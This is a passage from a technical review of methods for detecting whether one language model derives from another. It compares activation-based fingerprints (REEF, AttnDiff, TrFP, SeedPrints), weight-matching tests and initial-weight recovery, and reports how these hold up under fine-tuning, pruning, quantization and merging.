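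In its first tests, REEF clearly distinguished models derived from Llama 2-7B from unrelated ones. At layer 18, the derived models scored 0.9973 against Llama 2-7B, and the unrelated models scored 0.2223. The independent models OpenLLaMA and Amber also scored low. Scores stabilised after 200 to 300 probes. However, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2-7B as the known model in most of these comparisons.

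### How ordinary CKA overstates similarity

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported two problems with using CKA to recognise models. The first is that CKA can be high even for unrelated data. They computed a CKA of 0.976 between two tables of independent random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, the width of Llama 2-70B.

The diagonals of K and L cause this. The dot product of a random vector with itself is about 8,192, while its dot product with another random vector is typically only about 90 in size. K and L therefore both look like a multiple of the identity matrix, and their cosine is close to 1. For n probes and d coordinates, the expected score is roughly

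CKA ≈ d / (d + n)

which gives 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. With 2,000 probes it would still be 0.80, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 74,000.

A better solution is to leave out the diagonals, which only compare each probe with itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be K and L with zeros on the diagonal. The unbiased form of CKA replaces the numerator with

[tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·1ᵀK̃L̃1/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

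and changes the two terms in the denominator in the same way. The extra terms remove the averages without bringing back the diagonal. For the random tables, the score drops to 0.001. The correction takes almost no extra computing, so there is little reason to use the ordinary form.

This bias affects real activations less than random numbers, probably because real activations vary mainly along a few directions. REEF could not have given unrelated models a score of 0.22 if the bias alone produced a score of 0.95. Tang and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, 14 models in all. The correction lowered the average score for unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646, and the average for related pairs from 0.843 to 0.801.

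### Independent models come to resemble each other

The second problem remains after the correction. Tang and colleagues compared seven models with no known derivation between them: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. Their pairwise unbiased CKA scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for instance, scored 0.774.

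To find out whether the shared transformer design caused the similarity, they replaced all the weights with random ones and repeated the test. Most pairs then scored between 0.31 and 0.54, with an average of 0.46. The design and the shared inputs therefore explain some of the similarity, and training adds the rest. Other researchers have also seen independently trained models converge in this way. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models learn similar representations because they are modelling the same world.

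Similar activations are weak evidence of copying. Among the 14 models, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored higher against Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than against its own instruction-tuned version (0.674), so no single threshold could classify both pairs correctly.

The effect seems to depend on the models. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.37 between Llama 2-7B's chat version and Amber, and 0.42 between the chat version and OpenLLaMA. But it reports 0.86 between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM4-9B, and 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3-8B, although the models in each pair come from different developers. Llama 2-7B may be easy to tell apart from other models, which would help explain REEF's early success.

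The choice of probes matters too. In the SELF paper, Zhang and colleagues used REEF to compare Llama 2-7B with seven unrelated models, taking 200 probes from each of five datasets:

| Probe set | Subject | REEF scores of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | misconceptions | 0.19–0.24 |
| ConfAIde | privacy | 0.23–0.27 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | safety | 0.43–0.52 |
| ToxiGen | toxic language | 0.47–0.64 |
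| SST2 | film reviews | 0.59–0.68 |

With a threshold of 0.5, REEF flags none of the seven models on TruthfulQA and all seven on SST2. A dishonest accuser could therefore pick the most incriminating set of probes, as with HuRef's tokens, so the known model's owner should fix the probes in advance. To prevent anyone from training a copy to evade the probes, the owner could keep them secret, publish their SHA-256 hash first and reveal them later.

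### Attention changes and co-active units

Researchers have since looked for features of a running model that reveal more about its origin. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how a model's attention changes when replacing one word reverses a sentence's meaning, as when "parallel lines never intersect" becomes "parallel lines always intersect". They use 60 such pairs, ten each from code, mathematics, economics, medicine, everyday questions and safety.

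Each attention head produces a map of how much of its attention each token gives to each earlier one. For each pair of original and altered sentences, AttnDiff subtracts the original's map from the altered sentence's map and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair gives 3,072 numbers, which form one row of the model's table. AttnDiff then compares two models' tables using ordinary CKA.

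In its main examples, related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated ones below 0.22. A larger test by the same team, on 36 relatives of Llama 2-7B and 33 unrelated models, separated the two groups less clearly. With a threshold of 0.25, the method identified every relative but also flagged eight unrelated models. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated those false matches, but the method then missed eight relatives.

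CKA's bias may also affect AttnDiff. For random numbers in a table of this size, the expected score would be 0.98 (3,072/3,132). Singular values of attention changes are far from random, so the real effect must be smaller. But Zhang and colleagues found that unrelated models looked more alike with 15 or fewer sentence pairs, as would be expected from this bias.

FNF borrows a technique from brain imaging, where researchers look for regions that become active together. It runs each model on ten passages from Wikipedia and applies independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into sources that are as independent as possible. This gives 64 groups of co-active units per model. FNF averages each group's activity at every token, then computes its rank correlation with every group in the other model. The final score is the highest of the 4,096 correlations, after averaging over the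 passages.

Llama 2-7B and its chat version score 0.95. The two unrelated pairs with CKAs of 0.86 and 0.91 score only 0.26 and 0.32, so FNF seems to avoid part of the convergence problem. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 0.54 against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 0.58 against the earlier Qwen1.5-7B, both above 0.5, which Liu and colleagues call strong. They count models in the same series as relatives, but if Alibaba trained these models from separate random weights, the two scores are false positives. Raising the threshold would not help much, since Vicuna and Llama 2-7B's chat version, which both descend from Llama 2-7B, score only 0.60 against each other.

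FNF's formula also assumes that both models split a passage into the same number of tokens, which models with different tokenizers usually don't.

### Following the residual stream through the layers

Tang and colleagues based their method, TrFP, on the idea that two models can reach similar representations through different computations. It records what they call the model's computational trajectory, which is how much each layer changes the residual stream.

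Let h₀ be the stream's vector for the last token before the first layer, and hₗ the vector after layer l. TrFP computes three lengths or ratios of lengths for each layer:

ρₗ = |hₗ − hₗ₋₁| / |hₗ₋₁|

δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁

eₗ = |hₗ − h₀|

The first, ρ, is the size of the layer's change relative to the vector it received. The second, δ, is the difference between that ratio and the previous layer's, and TrFP sets it to zero for the first layer. The third, e, is the distance from the starting point. (The formula for ρ also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

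Take a model with two stream coordinates and three layers:

| Layer | Vector before | Change | Vector after | ρ | δ | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 5/5 = 1.0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (6, 8) | (−6, 0) | (0, 8) | 6/10 = 0.6 | −0.4 | 5 |
| 3 | (0, 8) | (0, −4) | (0, 4) | 4/8 = 0.5 | −0.1 | 3 |

The three changes have lengths of 5, 6 and 4, but the vector ends only 3 away from its starting point because the changes partly cancel. Swapping the two coordinates or rotating the whole stream would leave every number in the last three columns the same, because both preserve lengths. TrFP therefore still works after the rotation that defeats AWM's matching of embedding columns.

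Before comparing models, TrFP subtracts each layer's average over all 200 probe texts, separately for ρ, δ and e. If ρ is 0.6 for one text and averages 0.5 over all 200, TrFP uses only the difference, 0.1. This removes the pattern common to all texts and keeps how the model responds to each one. TrFP then divides each descriptor by its standard deviation over all layers and probes, so that the one with the largest numbers doesn't dominate. This step also cancels any uniform scaling of the stream.

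Each probe now has three numbers per layer, and TrFP takes the cosine between the two models' sets of three. For example, (1.2, −0.5, 0.3) and (1.0, −0.6, 0.4) have a cosine of 0.985. The final score is the average of these cosines over all probes and layers. If one model is deeper, TrFP picks evenly spaced layers from it. This would pair the wrong layers in SOLAR-10.7B, as would the stretching that Yoon and colleagues use, though the score might still work despite some mismatches.

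### The 56-model comparison

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP on eight versions of each of their seven models, including instruction-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones. They compared the base and instruction-tuned version of each with all the others, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. This is the test in which the direct weight cosine and HuRef cleared every unrelated pair but missed seven and six related ones. With the same threshold of 0.5, the methods that run the models gave these results:

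| Method | Unrelated pairs cleared (of 672) | Related pairs caught (of 98) | Average, unrelated pairs | Average, related pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0 | 98 | 0.728 | 0.889 |
| CREF (responses to concept-related inputs) | 14 | 98 | 0.692 | 0.898 |
| AttnDiff | 192 | 98 | 0.751 | 0.988 |
| TrFP | 672 | 98 | 0.248 | 0.887 |

REEF would have classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related, and AttnDiff 480 of them. TrFP made no errors. Its average score for unrelated pairs is well above zero, which suggests that independent models also follow somewhat similar trajectories, though the similarity is much weaker than between related models.

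TrFP made no errors when it used two of its three descriptors, ρ and e. With ρ alone, it missed two related pairs and flagged no unrelated ones. With e alone, it missed four related pairs and wrongly flagged 46 unrelated ones. The third descriptor, δ, was therefore unnecessary here, although Tang and colleagues found that it raised the scores of modified models.

The unrelated pairs come from only seven families, so they repeat the same 21 combinations of families. Zhu and colleagues' test has the same limitation, with pairs that repeat a small number of combinations. Even if the 21 combinations were independent trials, TrFP's actual false positive rate could be as high as 13% at 95% confidence. TrFP's designers ran the test themselves, and nobody else has yet published a comparable one.

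### Fitting the threshold to the method

A threshold of 0.5 is unfair to REEF when its scores for unrelated pairs average 0.728, because it flags unrelated models as related. In Zhang and colleagues' test of 69 models, REEF made the opposite error at the same threshold, missing eight of 36 related models but wrongly flagging none of the 33 unrelated ones. The meaning of a 0.5 score evidently depends on the models, probes and preprocessing, so a threshold fitted to the method and setting would be fairer.

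AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, and four groups have measured it for REEF, including *Beyond QA Matching* and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026):

| Test | Comparison | REEF's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AttnDiff | 36 relatives of Llama 2-7B and 33 unrelated models | 0.987 |
| Zeng and colleagues, *Beyond QA Matching* | 22 parents and 337 candidates from other families | 0.968 |
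| *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* | 29 pairs | 0.886 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SELF | 65 models from seven bases | 0.878 |

REEF is clearly far better than its result in the 56-model comparison suggests, but an examiner who can tolerate few false accusations would still miss many copies with it. In the SELF test, REEF identified 62.7% of related models at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 88.8% for HuRef and 97.9% for SELF, neither of which runs the models. An adapted version of HuRef also separated the 29 pairs perfectly.

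Ranking the candidate parents avoids the need for a threshold. REEF picked the right base model for all 48 modified models in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which used six base families. The task in *Beyond QA Matching* was harder because the 19 candidates included close relatives of the true parent, and REEF ranked the parent first for 15 of 22 models and in the top three for 21. Ranking can suggest where a model came from, but some candidate always comes first, even if the suspect model descends from none of them.

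An accusation therefore still needs a threshold. The examiner can't set one using shuffled copies of the known model, the method Zhu and colleagues use, because CKA ignores the order of coordinates and would give every shuffled copy the same score as the original. The best available substitute is to score the known model against many independent models of similar quality, using the same probes and preprocessing, and see how high the scores get.

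### The cost of running both models

Unlike a modelDNA scan, comparing activations requires the whole suspect model, and usually a graphics processor with enough memory to hold it. The known model only has to run once, because the examiner can store its activations.

The computation is short. REEF runs each model on 200 short texts, and AttnDiff on 120. Zhang and colleagues report that AttnDiff takes about five minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card. AttnDiff needs the full attention maps, which the fastest software for running models doesn't store, so the examiner has to use a slower mode. REEF needs only the layers up to the 18th. An examiner short of memory could load one layer at a time and run all 200 texts through it before loading the next.

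Running the models also avoids a practical problem with reading their files. In the 56-model comparison, the direct cosine could not be computed for seven models because GPTQ had packed their weights, but the methods that use activations could still be applied.

If the owner of the suspect model refuses to release its weights, the owner could run the probes and send back the activations. The examiner would then need some assurance that the activations came from the suspect model, since the owner could have run the probes through another one.

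## What survives quantization, pruning, merging and further training

A method may recognise a lightly fine-tuned model but miss one that has been pruned or trained on another trillion tokens. Zeng and colleagues tested their method, AWM, and four others on six kinds of modification. AWM lines up two models' coordinates before comparing their query and key matrices. For each kind of modification, they compared ten derived models with their parents, 60 in all. They also took ten independently trained models with about 7 billion weights and ten with about 13 billion, and compared every two of the same size, which gave 90 unrelated pairs.

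The table shows the share of derived models that each method detected at a false positive rate of 1%. There were only 90 unrelated pairs, so a derived model effectively had to score higher than all of them to be detected.

| Modification | Direct weight cosine | Standard deviation curves | HuRef | REEF | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
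| Multimodal extension | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Upcycling | 0% | 80% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Continued pretraining | 60% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Pruning | 10% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| All 60 models | 43% | 75% | 87% | 30% | 100% |

AWM gave unrelated pairs of models an average score of 0.5% for the smaller models and 0.3% for the larger ones, and no pair scored above 1.5%. REEF, which compares activations, gave unrelated pairs average scores of 42% and 47%. Many of these pairs scored above 80% and some above 95%, so REEF could only identify derived models that scored close to 100%.

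AWM's wide margin depends on the unbiased form of CKA. The fine-tuned models were on average 356 standard deviations away from the average unrelated pair with that form, but only 18 with the ordinary form.

Half of the 60 derived models descend from Llama 2, and the benchmark has no category for quantized or merged models. The direct cosine's result on fine-tuned models is also surprising, because other teams measured cosines above 0.99 for fine-tuned models and close to zero for unrelated ones. A single unrelated pair with a high score could have caused this result. Such a pair might score high if the test compared only blocks of the same shape, because two models with different matrix sizes may share little except their normalisation gains, which are nearly all positive.

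### Further training

Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2-7B with six models that other developers had trained further. Four of them show how the scores change as training continues:

| Model | Further training tokens | Direct weight cosine | HuRef | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7b | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7b | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.463 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
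| Code Llama-7b | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Llemma-7b | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 1.000 |

If the change to Code Llama's weights is uncorrelated with the original weights, a cosine of 0.533 implies that the change has about 2.5 times the squared norm of the original. Even with a change this large, the cosine is still far above the 0.034 average for unrelated models in the same paper.

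HuRef's score falls much faster with training because HuRef multiplies weight matrices together, which protects it against shuffling but compounds the changes to each matrix. Its attention table, EQᵀKEᵀ, is a product of four matrices. If training changes each one independently and leaves it with a cosine of 0.53 to the original, the product's cosine is only about 0.53⁴, or 0.08. The measured score is even lower, perhaps because Tang and colleagues used only rare tokens and the last two layers, which may not be typical of the whole model.

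The extra training hardly changes the scores from the three activation methods. But these scores are unusually high even for related models. In the 56-model comparison, related pairs averaged only about 0.89 with both REEF and TrFP. Llama 2-7B may score higher because it produces a few extremely large activations, which could dominate the scores and may persist through further training. The 56-model comparison included no models from the Llama 2 family, so it doesn't show how high an unrelated model would score against Llama 2-7B.

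Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on models with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. They report Z-scores, the number of standard deviations between a derived model's score and the average for unrelated pairs. Since a perfect AWM score of 100% is 355 standard deviations from that average, each one is worth about 0.28 percentage points. Converting the Z-scores gives these approximate AWM scores:

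| Derived model | Further training tokens | AWM score | HuRef, standard deviations from the unrelated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 500 billion | 76% | 39.5 |
| Code Llama-7B | 520 billion | 71% | 9.4 |
| CodeGemma-2B | 500 billion | 56% | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 trillion | 50% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.5 trillion | 38% | 0.6 |

Qwen2.5-Coder had five and a half times as much further training as Qwen2.5-Math, but its AWM score is only 12 points lower. Its score of 38% is still about 25 times the highest score of any unrelated pair. HuRef scores don't distinguish either Qwen model from an unrelated one.

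### Pruning

Tang and colleagues also tested six models from the Sheared-LLaMA project, whose developers pruned Llama 2-7B to 2.7 or 1.3 billion weights, retrained the result and then fine-tuned it on chats.

| Model | Direct weight cosine | HuRef | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B, just pruned | 0.030 | 0.572 | 0.631 | 0.994 | 0.910 |
| 2.7B, retrained | 0.028 | 0.407 | 0.674 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
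| 2.7B, fine-tuned on chats | 0.028 | 0.404 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 1.3B, just pruned | 0.023 | 0.450 | 0.674 | 0.990 | 0.884 |
| 1.3B, retrained | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.573 | 0.992 | 0.885 |
| 1.3B, fine-tuned on chats | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.424 | 0.991 | 0.885 |

Direct cosine similarity between weights fails once pruning shrinks the matrices. HuRef keeps part of the signal after pruning but loses more during retraining. AttnDiff and TrFP give nearly the same results for the pruned and retrained versions.

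REEF's scores are harder to interpret. Five of the six are below 0.728, the average for unrelated pairs in the 56-model comparison. But SELF (Zhang and colleagues) reports REEF scores of only about 0.2 for unrelated models against Llama 2-7B on the same dataset. A score of 0.57 could therefore be evidence for or against descent, depending on which unrelated models the examiner compares it with.

The 2.7B chat model's scores also look wrong. Fine-tuning a pruned model on chats shouldn't make it nearly identical to the original, and the two weight-based scores didn't rise. Tang and colleagues may have run a different model by mistake when they measured REEF and TrFP.

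AWM's scores come to 84% to 93% for the Sheared-LLaMA models and 97% for two Llama-3.1-Minitron models, which Nvidia pruned from Llama 3.1-8B. Scores are much lower for Meta's pruned models, Llama 3.2-3B (30%) and Llama 3.2-1B (3.8%).

The amount of retraining probably explains the difference. The Sheared-LLaMA models were retrained on about 50 billion tokens and Nvidia's on 94 billion, while Meta reports up to 9 trillion for Llama 3.2. A narrower residual stream can't be the main cause, because Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and Llama 3.2-1B both have streams half as wide as their parents'.

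AWM's weakest result is for Llama 3.2-1B, which still scores 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs. That gap is less conclusive than it would be if unrelated scores followed a normal distribution, because high scores are evidently more common than that distribution predicts. The highest unrelated pair is 4 standard deviations above the average, which would happen in only about one in 350 sets of 90 normally distributed scores. An examiner would get stronger evidence from Zhu and colleagues' robust test, which matched 13 of Llama 3.2-1B's 16 layers to layers of Llama 3.1-8B.

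### Upcycling and multimodal extension

Upcycling, which converts a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model, normally keeps the attention matrices, so AWM is well suited to upcycled models. Six models upcycled from Llama 2-7B, all called LLaMA-MoE, scored 92% to 94%. Three other models scored lower, with 67% for a Mixtral model against Mistral 7B, 49% for Qwen1.5-MoE against Qwen-1.8B, and 42% for MiniCPM-MoE against MiniCPM-2B. These three probably had more training after the conversion.

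The direct cosine identified none of the ten upcycled models. It would probably have worked better if Zeng and colleagues had limited it to the attention matrices.

REEF did no better than guessing on upcycled models, with an AUC of 0.51. The LLaMA-MoE developers divided the original hidden units among the experts instead of copying all of them into each one. Since the router picks only a few experts for each token, most of the original units are not used for that token. The activations can therefore change a lot even if the attention weights barely change.

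To make a language model multimodal, developers typically attach an encoder that turns images or sound into vectors, then train the language model to use them. This doesn't require large changes to the original weights. AWM gave four LLaVA-type models, which accept images or video, scores of 99.9% against their Llama parents. Six Qwen models for images or audio scored at least 82%.

REEF identified none of the ten multimodal models. This is hard to explain, because LLaVA's weights are almost identical to Llama 2's and the two should produce similar activations on the same text. Zeng and colleagues don't give a reason, but it may be how they ran the multimodal models or which layer they recorded.

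### Quantization and merging

Tang and colleagues compared Falcon3-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-1.7B with copies quantized by GPTQ. GPTQ's packed files again made it impossible to compute the direct cosine. AttnDiff gave the copies scores of 0.98 to 0.99, TrFP 0.83 to 0.92 and REEF 0.73 to 0.85. TrFP and REEF gave them lower scores than they gave Code Llama, whose weights had changed far more. This is further evidence that both methods are usually less stable than the Llama 2 results suggest.

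HuRef scored 0.98 and 0.999 for two of the quantized copies, but only 0.007 for OLMo-2-7B. A fault in unpacking the OLMo file seems more likely to have caused the low score than rounding alone, since rounding barely lowered the direct cosine of Bin Adil and Aamir's 4-bit Mistral copy.

For merging, Tang and colleagues used EvoLLM-JP-7B, a Japanese mathematics model that the company Sakana AI made by combining three others. They compared it with each of its parents, shisa-gamma-7b-v1, WizardMath-7B-1.1 and Abel-7B-002:

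| Method | Scores against the three parents |
|---|---|
| Direct weight cosine | 0.999 |
| AttnDiff | 0.994–0.997 |
| HuRef | 0.93–0.95 |
| REEF | 0.89–0.93 |
| TrFP | 0.80–0.81 |

All three parents descend from Mistral 7B, which largely explains the high scores. Write two parents as W + Δ₁ and W + Δ₂, where W is the shared base. Merging them with shares α and 1 − α gives

α(W + Δ₁) + (1 − α)(W + Δ₂) = W + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂

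The base keeps its full weight for any value of α, and only the changes shrink. If those changes are small, the merged model will closely resemble any light fine-tune of Mistral 7B, including ones that Sakana AI never used. The test shows that each method can still recognise the shared base, but not that it can identify the parents. Identifying them requires methods that compare the changes and estimate the merge proportions.

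### LeafBench

The LeafBench benchmark (Shao and colleagues, 2025) includes several quantized and merged models. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to compare their method with four others. They compared 12 known models, six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with a pool of 58 models, giving 696 pairs. The table shows the AUC for each modification. The gradient method compares how a training step would change each model's weights.

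| Modification | Standard deviation curves | HuRef | REEF | Gradient method | SeedPrints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official instruction tuning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.873 | 0.745 | 0.970 |
| Small trained add-ons, such as LoRA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.724 | 1.000 |
| Quantization | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.871 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Merging | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
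| Distillation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.840 | 1.000 |

The distilled models presumably started from the known models' weights, as the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models did, because HuRef and the standard deviation curves could hardly have recognised them all otherwise.

Both methods do much better on LeafBench than on Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, but the results are compatible. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, the standard deviation curves also recognised every model changed by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or multimodal extension. They mostly failed on continued pretraining and pruning, which have no separate categories in LeafBench. In the conference version of *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that testing mainly on fine-tuned models can give a false sense of safety because such models are much easier to recognise.

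REEF's results in LeafBench vary with the known model. Its AUC was at least 0.997 for the Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families but only 0.75 for the Llama 2-7B base model. The low AUC is unexpected because Llama 2-7B's descendants had nearly perfect REEF scores in Tang and colleagues' test. Either the descendants scored lower in LeafBench or unrelated models scored almost as high. The low AUC also casts doubt on the idea that REEF did well in its first tests because Llama 2-7B is easy to tell apart from other models.

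### Why papers disagree

Three teams have compared Code Llama-7B with Llama 2-7B using some of the same methods. Zeng and colleagues' figures are conversions from their Z-scores:

| Method | Tang and colleagues | Tong and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight cosine | 0.53 | 0.69 | not given |
| HuRef | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| REEF | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.82 |

The weights are the same in each case, so the differences must come from how the teams applied the methods. HuRef requires the examiner to choose tokens and layers, and REEF requires a choice of probes, layer and preprocessing. Even the direct cosine depends on whether the examiner includes the embedding table and the normalisation gains. REEF's scores for the Sheared-LLaMA models also differ, at about 0.95 in Zeng and colleagues' test but 0.42 to 0.67 for five of the six models in Tang and colleagues' test.

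The teams also use different thresholds. Tang and colleagues call two models related if they score at least 0.5, so Code Llama's direct cosine of 0.53 counts as a match. Tong and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8, so their score of 0.69 counts as a miss even though it is higher.

The threshold also affects how well the older methods appear to do in one of Tong and colleagues' own experiments. They trained a small model on web text and then continued training it on program code. A second model, which started from different random weights, went through the same two stages. They then compared both with the first model as it was before the code training:

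| Method | True descendant | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight cosine | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| HuRef | 0.123 | 0.026 |
| REEF | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| Standard deviation curves | 0.489 | 0.445 |

The direct cosine and HuRef both scored the true descendant clearly above the independent model, so a threshold fitted to independent models would have separated the two. Of the four methods, only REEF ranked the independent model higher. Tong and colleagues conclude that all four failed, because none gave the descendant a score of 0.8.

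Results also depend on which unrelated models are tested. Their REEF scores were much lower in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark than in Tang and colleagues', so a threshold based on the first benchmark could produce many false matches in the second.

### Why the traces last

Long training can change most of a model's weight values, but it does not reorder the hidden units. Code Llama's units are still in the same order as Llama 2's, which is why Zhu and colleagues could recognise it so clearly with their matching tests.

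Some traces date from before any training. Tong and colleagues showed that a model's random starting weights, which depend on the seed, still affect its predictions after training.

In the first test, an untrained Llama-style model received 10,000 sequences of random tokens. Its top predictions were spread unevenly over the vocabulary, with about 20% of the tokens accounting for the top prediction on 80% of the sequences. Models with other seeds favoured different tokens. Training on real text changed these preferences almost completely, but their correlation with the original ones levelled off at about 0.006, which was small but consistently above chance.

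SeedPrints tests for this remnant. It feeds both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings and records their final activations or their scores for each token. It then selects the output coordinates whose averages are among the lowest in both models and checks, for each one, whether the two models rank the inputs in a similar order.

The measure is Kendall's tau, the share of input pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If one model ranks three inputs A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, two of the three pairs are in the same order and tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. SeedPrints then tests whether the tau values for the two models are higher than those for tables of random numbers, and reports a match if the p-value is below 0.01.

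Tong and colleagues trained four 12-layer models on about 10 billion tokens of web text. The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. When the researchers used final activations to compare each trained model with its own untrained version, they got p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.003. When they compared each trained model with the untrained version of another, no p-value was below 0.035.

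The signal is much stronger between a finished model and its light fine-tunes, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna against Llama 2-7B. The p-value for Code Llama was 0.002, which would be too weak for a search through thousands of models.

These p-values also lack the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues' exact tests. They show that two models agree more than random numbers would, but independent models might do so too, for example because they share a design. Reordering the residual stream would probably defeat SeedPrints too, because the random vectors would no longer line up with their intended coordinates.

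### Recovering the initial numbers

In some models, part of the initial weights has survived training almost unchanged. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used these remnants to infer which chips had generated the initial weights of several Chinese models. The results appeared in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

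PyTorch, the software that most developers use for training, splits random number generation among a chip's processor cores. The number of cores affects where each random number ends up (Antipov, 2026, *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*). The same seed therefore produces different arrangements on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which have 132 cores, and its newer Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152.

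DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for ones that reproduced the remnants. With that many attempts, the best match expected by chance is about 8 standard deviations above the average. For six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, the strongest matches were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it, and all were for Blackwell layouts. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

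For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue regenerated the starting weights on a Blackwell chip and compared 469 rows with the published file. According to Antipov, 461 rows had a correlation above 0.99 and 445 were identical to the last bit, but a Hopper chip could not reproduce them. Training had evidently never changed those 445 rows, perhaps because they belong to tokens that never occurred in the training data.

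The finding concerns only the chip that generated the starting weights, so the developers could have trained the models on other hardware. Unemployment Labs considers training on Blackwell likely but not proven. A specially configured AMD chip could also produce the same pattern. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The weights also don't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke US export controls. Chinese developers can, for instance, rent computing power in foreign data centres.

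Recovered starting weights can also help an examiner trace lineage. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as Kimi K3, so DePue suggests it may be K3 with further training. Most of the weights in Kimi K2.7-Code, another Moonshot model, come from the company's Hopper period, but a small part matches a Blackwell chip, so its developers may have added new weights to an older model.

A shared seed doesn't prove that one model descends from another, since two teams may have used the same default. An examiner would also need to find similarities that arose during training, such as closely matching values in rows that training changed.

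## Merged models and family trees

The comparisons described so far can show that two models started from the same weights, but not which came first or how many steps separate them. *Who Built This Model?* tested AWM, HuRef and the standard deviation curves on pairs of models with a shared base, and all three gave these pairs high scores. An examiner who finds a match still has to work out whether the known model is the suspect's parent, grandparent or sibling.

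Related base models cause the same difficulty. For instance, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B v0.1 may also match v0.3. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner, modelDNA, reports a tie instead of naming a parent if two candidates from one family both pass its threshold and their probabilities differ by no more than 0.03.

### Telling a parent from a sibling

The distance between two sets of weights is more useful here than the cosine. Suppose each round of fine-tuning adds a change with 0.1% of the power of the base's weights, and changes from different rounds are uncorrelated. Such changes add up like the sides of a right triangle, so two rounds move the weights √2 times as far as one:

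| Known model's relation to the suspect | Rounds of training between them | Distance | Direct weight cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 1.00 | 0.9995 |
| Grandparent or sibling | 2 | 1.41 | 0.9990 |
| Parent's sibling | 3 | 1.73 | 0.9985 |

All these cosines would pass any reasonable threshold, but the parent is clearly the nearest model. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found the same pattern in a family of 21 image-recognition models, where the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them in the family tree. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, joined the nearest models in 25 small families of language models and recovered every parent-child link.

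Models trained with LoRA can be compared more precisely by the rank of the difference between their weights. A LoRA fine-tune of rank 16 differs from its parent by a matrix of rank 16 at most, while two such fine-tunes of the same parent can differ by a matrix of rank 32. For models trained with various LoRA ranks, comparing ranks instead of distances raised the accuracy of the reconstructed trees from 0.78 to 1.0.

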